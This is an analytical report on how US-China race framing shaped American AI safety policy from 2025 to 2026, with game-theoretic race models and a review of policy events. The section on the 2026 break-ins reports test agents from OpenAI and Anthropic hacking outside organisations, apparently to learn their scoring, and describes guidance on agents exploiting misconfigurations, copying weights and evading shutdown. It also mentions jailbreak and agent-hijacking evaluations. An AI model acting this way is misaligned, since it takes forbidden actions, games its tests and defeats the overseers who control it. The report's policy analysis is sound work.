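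A second test compares departments within the American government. The Labor Department has as much reason as the Pentagon to care about machines that could do most human work, but far less reason to think about China. If AGI enters official language because AI is improving, labour officials should write about it about as often as defence officials do. If they rarely mention it while the Pentagon has a committee on it, that would suggest the cause is rivalry, or at least the military's interest in new technology.

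Progress in AI is probably a better explanation than rivalry with China for why American officials discuss AGI at all, but it doesn't explain as well what some of them proposed. After seeing the same progress in 2024, some people proposed limiting the training of large models, others proposed defining AGI, and the Commission, whose job was to watch China, wanted the United States to build it first.

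## Why might race framing weaken safety concern, and when might it strengthen it?

Rivalry with China persuaded some officials that the United States should build AGI, and it could also make them more willing to take risks with it. Many precautions take time, so people who fear losing a race may drop some to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, in which the teams could be companies or countries.

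### A model of the trade between safety and speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

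The parameter μ measures how much capability matters. When it is high, teams differ so much in skill that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins, but when it is low, the most reckless team has a good chance of winning.

The other important number is enmity, e, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's safe victory. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

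In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams all face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ.
2. Beating a rival makes a difference only if the AI is safe, since a disaster is equally bad whoever causes it. The AI is safe with probability s, and winning is then worth e more than losing. The expected gain is about ε × se/μ.
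3. The team also runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The expected cost is ε × 1/n.
4. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which means that se/μ = 1/n.

Solving for s gives μ/(ne). Safety can't go above 1, so the full rule is s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and there is no disaster. An enmity of 1 gives s = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. The two cases differ only in the teams' opinion of each other, not in the technology. At the higher enmity, each team builds a safe AI a quarter of the time. If both had kept full precautions, each would have built one half the time, but either team could then have improved its own chances by cutting its precautions slightly.

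In the model, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster, as adding enmity does. Five teams with enmity e = 1 choose a safety level of s = 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent.

More information can also make the race more dangerous. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
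| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it could lose its lead by taking many precautions.

### Dominance framing as a claim about enmity

Officials who present lasting superiority as the prize are in effect claiming that enmity (e) is high, because the loser has no second chance if the winner stays ahead permanently. Enmity would be lower in a race for export sales, since a country that lost could buy the winner's products and compete again the next year.

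Michael Kuiken's remark that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week" implies that e is above 0, but not how far above. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which puts e below 1 even for Nazi Germany.

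The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang cite it in *Superintelligence Strategy* and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Taken literally, the slogan means that a rival's victory is worse than a catastrophe. This puts e above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

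### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that safety measures always slow development. Gilad Abiri disputes this for regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Some AI precautions probably help the developer commercially, since a company that learns why its AI gives false answers can sell a better product. Others delay development by design, and a developer that stops training for three months to investigate an alarming test result will normally finish later. The model's assumption fits this kind of precaution well, which may be the kind that matters most if people are about to lose control of AI.

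The assumption of a single winner is more doubtful. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a rival can catch up that fast, coming second is not a catastrophe, and e should be low. But a gap measured in ordinary times is a poor guide to what would happen if AI began to improve itself quickly. Even then, the leader might not be able to dominate others. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

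The teams in the model also can't make an agreement and check that the others keep it. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify one, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. That seems optimistic if superintelligence grows out of the models that companies already sell. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, which would leave inspectors with too many places to watch. The model suggests a further difficulty, which is that inspectors would ideally check each side's precautions without revealing who was ahead.

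### How talk of a race could do harm by itself

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations to reduce enmity, which talk of a race could increase. In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that such language carries risks even if nobody is racing. Officials who call AI a race encourage everyone to judge policies by speed. Anyone who proposes a precaution then has to show that it won't slow the country down, while people who want to go faster don't have to show that doing so is safe. Foreign governments also hear this language and may start racing.

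Abiri calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk oversight could remove. This is a much stronger claim than saying the rival is dangerous. In the worked example, even two teams with an enmity of 1 keep half their precautions, because a team gains nothing by winning with an unsafe AI. Someone who fears China as much as a disaster can therefore still reject the Regulation Sacrifice.

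The argument that race rhetoric weakens concern about safety is plausible but hard to prove, because distrust between governments may cause both the rhetoric and the neglect of joint safety work. A race can do damage more directly through secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect racing countries to share less, which would make it harder for their scientists to work together on safety and for the public to discuss the risks.

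### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the two premises that an advocate of racing needs, but argue that these make racing a bad idea. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. Without that advantage, being first would matter much less. The other is that states are reasonably rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do, since a rival that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

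If both premises are true, China would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or by a limited strike on data centres, even at some risk of war. Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States might avoid this:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might conceal how far it had got. This would be difficult, because a project of that size uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and staff.
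- China might hold off because it thought it could win. It would think so only if the race were close, and in a close race nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a further problem, because a country that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the model without paying to train it. The United States loses its lead if it can't keep spies out, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack.

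The military premise also implies that losing control would be worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would be almost impossible to stop if it disobeyed. It would also have to improve extremely quickly to gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would make a coup far more likely, so the project could end the American democracy it was meant to defend.

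They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back, provided that it trusts the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

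Suppose Washington thinks that Beijing will hold back with probability p. With these payoffs, holding back is worth 10p to Washington and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. But that threshold depends on the payoff for building alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, Washington would need to be more than 50 percent confident that Beijing would hold back. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Leaders who expected to control the winning AI might value winning alone more than their citizens would.

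Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to its models of the race. It finds that these shared dangers could create conditions for states to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a rational state might build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it builds because that is the smaller risk.

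The better choice in this case also depends on enmity, e. Suppose China would be as careful as the United States, with the same 10 percent risk of losing control. The 20 percent chance of a Chinese project then consists of a 2 percent chance of disaster and an 18 percent chance of a safe Chinese victory. If holding back has no other downside for the United States, building is better only when 0.02 + 0.18e is greater than 0.10, which means e is above about 0.44. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, holding back would be better at any enmity up to 1.

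The argument works only against people who accept its premises. An official who wants AI to make America richer and its armed forces stronger, but doesn't expect a decisive weapon, can reject the first premise. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most of Washington held this more modest view in 2024, and say that this view doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Their argument therefore applies much better to the US-China Commission's AGI programme than to the AI Action Plan's contest for market share.

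The prediction of an attack is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But leaders who dismissed superintelligence would also be unlikely to guard against losing control of it.

### The case that a lead buys time

Supporters of racing can also argue from safety. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disagrees with them, sums up their view as "if we don't build it, then they will", and the result will be worse. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster if a careful country built it first and a 40 percent risk if a careless one did. If one of them is certain to build it, even someone with no preference between the two governments should want the careful one to be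 first. This argument depends on whether somebody will build it and on who is more careful, not on enmity. Chinese scientists and officials have also worried about loss of control, so American officials can't just assume that China would be the careless one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending some months on alignment at the most dangerous stage. The Armstrong model supports him up to a point. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its probability of success. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so s can be as high as Δ/e.

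At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and one that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety. A bigger lead therefore increases safety if enmity stays the same. But if enmity rises to 1 while the lead grows from 0.25 to 0.5, s stays at 0.5. A government gains no safety if it doubles its lead by convincing both countries that defeat would be twice as bad.

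A national programme might also reduce the number of competitors. In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1 choose a safety level of s = 0.4. If they merged into two rival national projects and enmity doubled to 1, s would rise to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most helpful way to reduce their number. But the Commission proposed contracts for several companies and did not ask them to merge.

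Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner didn't make clear how his plan would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then get China to accept American safety rules. The US government would also have to care enough about alignment to use its lead for it, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. By Katzke and Futerman's argument about close races, a lead large enough to provide spare months may also be large enough to provoke an attack.

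### Locks, tests and shared fear

Rivalry can justify some precautions directly. A government that wouldn't pay for alignment research might pay to keep Chinese spies away from model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends guarding the weights from terrorists and other rogue actors too. Strict limits on copying weights could also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. The Action Plan used rivalry as a reason to test American models for weapons risks.

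These measures deal mainly with security. A well-guarded model can still pursue goals that nobody intended, and the security may keep out independent researchers who would have noticed. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme secrecy could deter talented people from joining a project, and that concentrating the project in a few secure places would make it easier to attack.

National security framing can still bring loss of control to officials' attention. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that AGI would create five problems: sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in power between countries, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability. Loss of control falls under artificial entities, so the senators heard about it as a defence problem alongside weapons and rivals. *Artificial General Intelligence's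 Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) opens with a company that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button, an example officials can understand without any prior interest in AI safety.

His list isn't an argument for racing. In a talk on the same subject, he warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A crash programme to get a wonder weapon first, for example, could increase instability and leave less time to learn how to control artificial entities.

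Fear of a shared disaster could also hold both countries back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it thinks the project threatens its survival. If each side knows this, neither can expect to build superintelligence undisturbed, so neither has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a mistake because rivals would not wait for it to succeed. They still want the United States to compete in chips and drones, but not to race to superintelligence.

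Katzke and Futerman see the same threat of sabotage as a path to war. Deterrence requires each side to know what would provoke an attack and to be able to stop in time. That was easier with missiles, which satellites could count, than it would be with an AI improving itself inside a data centre. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists possible attacks, from hacking data centres to bombing their power supplies. He also co-wrote an April 2025 post, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to such critics that the impulse to sabotage exists anyway and that governments need measures to make it stabilising.

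Experts also disagree about whether faster AGI development would make war more likely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, considers whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that accelerating development could improve stability by shortening that period. It would also leave less time for safety research.

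*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI systems more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. Officials could then act on their fear of China without treating every precaution as a loss of speed.

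### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about values, because no experiment can show how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a disaster that kills everyone. Evidence can help answer other questions, such as whether Chinese developers are less careful, how long particular precautions take, and whether inspectors could detect a secret project.

It is harder to know whether a country would use its lead to be more cautious. In the model, the leader loses nothing by slowing down, because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and a narrow win is as good as a wide one. A real government would have only a rough estimate of its lead and would probably want a wide margin. Its officials might also have won support for the programme by warning Congress that China was close behind, and they would then find it hard to ask for a six-month pause.

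The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because almost everyone on it kept working after the fear of a German bomb had proved unfounded. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and a country might find it easier to give up some of its lead for safety in peacetime.

A government could make its promise to be cautious more believable by deciding in advance which test results would make it slow down, for how long, and who would give the order. It would also have to publish enough for outsiders to check that it had kept to the rule, which would be difficult if it were trying to hide the programme from China.

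## What has happened to safety work and safety language under the race framing?

Race framing could affect safety concern in three ways. Officials might drop safety work because it slows the country down. They might keep testing AI but look mainly for what an enemy could do with it, which would turn safety concern into security concern. Or rivalry might lead the government to take up safety concern as well, as some witnesses at the June 2025 House hearing hoped.

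There are American examples of all three since January 2025. But an event is evidence about race framing only if rivalry was a reason for it. The order that made the first large cut to safety policy didn't mention a rival.

### The end of Biden's AI order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It is the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons given at the start of the document are diversity programmes, open borders and climate "extremism". Trump did not mention China or a race in it, or explain what was wrong with the AI order. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the requirement that companies report on their most powerful models.

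Three days later, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) gave reasons specific to AI. It said Trump was keeping a promise to end "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", and claimed that Biden's requirements would threaten "American technological leadership". Leadership implies that someone else is behind, but most of the fact sheet's argument is about burdens on companies.

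In Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's executive order on AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. Officials were therefore to judge Biden's safety measures by their effect on dominance. The order also called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a demand that comes from American party politics.

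In *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, Grant attributed the revocation of Biden's AI order to competition with China, a motive the revocation itself did not mention, though she also called it a campaign pledge. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, four months before the US-China Commission called for a race to AGI and six months before DeepSeek's model alarmed Washington. The platform objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump would probably have revoked the order even if China had no AI industry.

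Biden's other main text on AI safety, a national security memorandum, lasted longer. The January order directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda, but Trump did not replace the one on AI until June 2026. In that memorandum, Biden asked for tests of dangerous models and cited rivalry to justify much of the policy. Its survival until 2026 is some evidence that safety tasks are harder to remove when they have a national security purpose. The evidence is weak, because agencies can ignore parts of a memorandum that is still in force.

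### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea, had focused on safety. Vance said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about AI opportunity, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He later said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", adding that it would be won with power plants and chip factories.

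This is the clearest case of a senior official using race language to push safety aside. Near the end, Vance added that he was not dismissing all concerns about safety, but that "focus matters".

When Vance talked about safety in his speech, his main target was regulation, and most of his reasons had little to do with a foreign rival. He said excessive regulation could kill a new industry, and he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He also complained about European laws on privacy and online content, and about image generators that depicted George Washington as black. He discussed foreign adversaries in a different part of the speech, where he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. There he called for more security and promised to protect American chips and models from those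 regimes.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, pointed out that Vance aimed part of his speech at Beijing without naming China. CyberScoop (2025), which covers cybersecurity, concluded that the administration would prioritise innovation and competition with China over safety. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, contrasted the speech with earlier summits where campaigners had tried to slow or pause AI development. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

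The United States also declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries signed (Associated Press, 2025). China was among them. Britain, which had hosted the first safety summit, didn't sign either, so refusing to sign doesn't by itself show that a country had stopped caring about safety.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Rivalry is a theme throughout the centre's new tasks, although he didn't give it as his reason for the change.

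Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute's job as defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them. Biden's 2024 security memorandum had added specific tests. Set beside Lutnick's list, the differences are these:

| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Understand AI's risks and advise on reducing them | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
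| Testing American models | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, malicious action by the model itself, and automated development of other dangerous models | Voluntary tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | No comparable task in the memorandum | Assess adversaries' AI, including hidden back doors and foreign influence, and the state of international competition |
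| Work abroad | A network of similar institutes in other countries | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure American dominance of standards |

The tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers continued, but the list omitted those for malicious action and automated development, as did the Action Plan a month later. CAISI could still run them, because the words "such as" left the list open, but the focus on "demonstrable" risks discouraged this. In June 2025 it was much easier for an official to show that a model helped with hacking than to show that a model would escape its developer's control. A loss of control may already have done harm by the time anyone can demonstrate it.

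Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited that continuity to support from both parties and from industry. Carvao (2025) thought the change put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" and moved away from reducing long-term risk. The table supports MacKenzie on weapons testing and Carvao on loss of control.

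CAISI's early evaluations followed the new list. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

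CAISI also looked for weaknesses in American models. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the centre had found flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine the flaws to take over the computer that the agent was using. CAISI told OpenAI, which said it fixed the problem within one business day. The problem was repaired privately, whereas CAISI publicly warned against using foreign models after it evaluated DeepSeek.

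Both evaluations dealt mainly with what a hostile person or state could do through a model. They are good evidence that safety work had turned into security work. They also protected ordinary users, who would be worse off if an agent obeyed a hacker, no matter who had made the agent.

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its purpose section places the United States "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and continues, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Rivalry is the order's first reason for removing rules, whereas it was missing or secondary in the earlier decisions.

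The order then lists three complaints about state laws, and these complaints would apply even if the United States had no rival. The first is that fifty sets of rules are hard for companies, especially start-ups, to follow. The second is that some laws, for example a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, may force "ideological bias" into models. The third is that some laws reach beyond the state's borders.

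As the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains, the order does not overturn any state law. It puts pressure on the states in several ways:

1. The attorney general sets up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The commerce secretary publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. States on that list lose access to some of the money in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allows. Other agencies consider similar conditions for their grants.
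4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when its own rules override them.
5. Two White House advisers draft a bill for Congress to replace conflicting state laws.

The bill must not override lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. These exceptions don't include rules about catastrophic risks from frontier models, although the advisers may add other topics. The commerce secretary must also identify laws that might compel developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution. That could affect laws like the one California passed in September 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The order doesn't name that law, so the officials who apply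 the test will decide whether it is "onerous".

The order is the strongest evidence that race framing crowded safety out. It doesn't weigh the harm that a state law might prevent against the delay it might cause. It asks for a national standard that protects children, copyright and communities, but not for one that keeps AI under human control. Still, part of the order might have gone ahead without the race. OpenAI and Google had both asked for relief from state laws nine months earlier, and companies usually prefer one set of rules to fifty.

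### When American agents broke in

Until the summer of 2026, an official could dismiss loss of control as speculative. Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In both cases the danger came from American systems doing things their developers had not asked for, rather than from a foreign state.

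In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI announced a wider pause later that month.

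Trump responded by citing the race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" from a New York Times article published two days after Amodei's essay. His other response, reported in the article's headline, was that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. On 26 September he refused to put "brakes" on the industry and again cited the American lead over China.

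China was therefore a stated reason for not slowing down. It was an odd reason, because Trump was also saying that the lead was a year or more, and a government that far ahead could accept a pause of several weeks and still lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Trump treated the lead as something to keep, as dominance framing does, and on that view no lead is large enough to justify giving up part of it.

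Three days later he signed the White House Accord. He refused to slow the companies down but asked them to police themselves, in commitments that didn't mention China. According to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, Head Topics' summary of an Associated Press report, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept such promises.

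### Safety language returns

The agencies went into much more detail. On 16 October 2026, the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as the first government effort of this kind.

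The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", in which "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI. The term covers cases where one or more AI agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that break the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. The AI system causes such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target.

The agencies distinguish security concerns from safety concerns by the source of the harm, and they use the term "control incident" for the second. Suppose an agent that books travel for a company sends money to a stranger's account. If the agent followed an instruction that a hacker had hidden on a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and the hacker as the primary cause. If nobody told the agent to send the money and it did so to finish its task, that could be a control incident.

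Although the president had refused to slow the industry, his agencies were now advising companies to assume that their agents will misbehave. Companies should apply controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should give an agent only the access it needs, stop it from copying its own weights, and be able to shut it down quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that companies should notify the government and confirm that they have contained the problem before agents resume work.

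All ten practices are voluntary, but this is the strongest official expression of safety concern since Trump took office.

It is less clear whether rivalry helped bring it about. The National Institute of Standards and Technology presented the practices as carrying out a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. Since the plan's purpose is to win a race, the practices could be safety work that came into government with the rivalry. But the plan's section on incidents relied little on the threat of an enemy. The agencies wrote about uninstructed agents after agents had broken into real companies, and those events probably explain the new subject better than the plan does, though the plan gave the agencies an authorised reason to publish.

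The office that helped write the practices was now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump's order on terminology. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings that embarrassed the industry.

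Head Topics, a second-hand summary that needs some caution, reports that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Its regular assessments had apparently stopped by August, just after the break-ins made them most useful.

With $10 million and no permanent director, the centre can write good advice, but it can't test every frontier model thoroughly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, explained in the same report that agents are harder to test than earlier systems. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss anything harmful it did in the process. None of the reports attributes the centre's troubles to competition with China, and neglect or political control is at least as likely a cause.

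### How much was the race to blame?

The stated reasons differ from one event to the next, and so do the other likely causes:

| Event | Was rivalry a stated reason? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | No, apart from "leadership" in a later fact sheet | Change of party; dislike of regulation |
| Paris speech, February 2025 | Partly, since the future was something to be "won" | Suspicion of large companies and of European rules |
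| AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025 | No, but several new tasks concern rivals | Dislike of regulation |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Yes | Company requests; conflicting state rules |
| Refusal of "brakes", September 2026 | Yes | Dislike of regulation |
| Incident practices, October 2026 | No | The break-ins |

The change of party is the best alternative explanation for the early events. Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead of China and said so at length in the October 2024 memorandum, yet they asked for tests of dangerous models in the same document. When the president changed in January 2025, the rivalry was much the same as it had been three months earlier.

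A general dislike of regulation explains much of what the new president's officials did. Vance's complaints about European privacy law have nothing to do with Chinese AI, and the order that revoked Biden's AI policy also attacked climate rules for burdening businesses. These officials would probably have opposed most AI regulation even without a race. The race gave them an argument that could also persuade people who don't mind regulation in other fields.

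Company lobbying explains the order against state laws better than it explains CAISI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that people still believe in sacrificing oversight for speed because the belief suits companies that want freedom, politicians who want a simple story and a public inclined to see competition everywhere. However, while companies asked for relief from state rules, industry groups also supported keeping a federal testing centre, and in 2026 two of the leading companies slowed their own training without a legal order.

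Taking these causes into account, race framing had its largest effects in shaping what the government's testers looked for and in giving Trump his reason for refusing to slow down after the break-ins. It also contributed to the order against state laws, but probably did little to end Biden's order.

### Does talk of China change what the public wants?

Unlike official documents, a survey experiment can show how race framing affects voters, because the researchers choose at random who reads about the race and then compare the groups' answers.

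Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included an experiment in their June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *American Attitudes and Trends*. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, others read about the danger of war or about risks to humanity as a whole, and a control group read nothing more. The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

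On average, people leaned towards supporting both military investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Those who had read about the danger of war favoured cooperation over military investment. This suggests that fear of falling behind doesn't automatically make people reject cooperation on safety, and that warnings about the dangers of a race can persuade people to favour it. But every group had read about a race, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the race framing itself. It also didn't measure support for rules on American companies, and it took place more than four years before ChatGPT.

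A better experiment would give one group a passage about new AI systems and another group the same passage plus a sentence about China's progress. Both groups would then say whether the government should require safety tests that delay a release by three months. The passage shouldn't quote a politician, because Republicans and Democrats might respond to the name instead of the argument.

By November 2026 voters had heard almost two years of official talk about winning the race, and many still cared about AI as a domestic issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in the poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll doesn't show how many of them were worried about AI systems going out of control,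 since some may have been thinking of data centres raising electricity bills.

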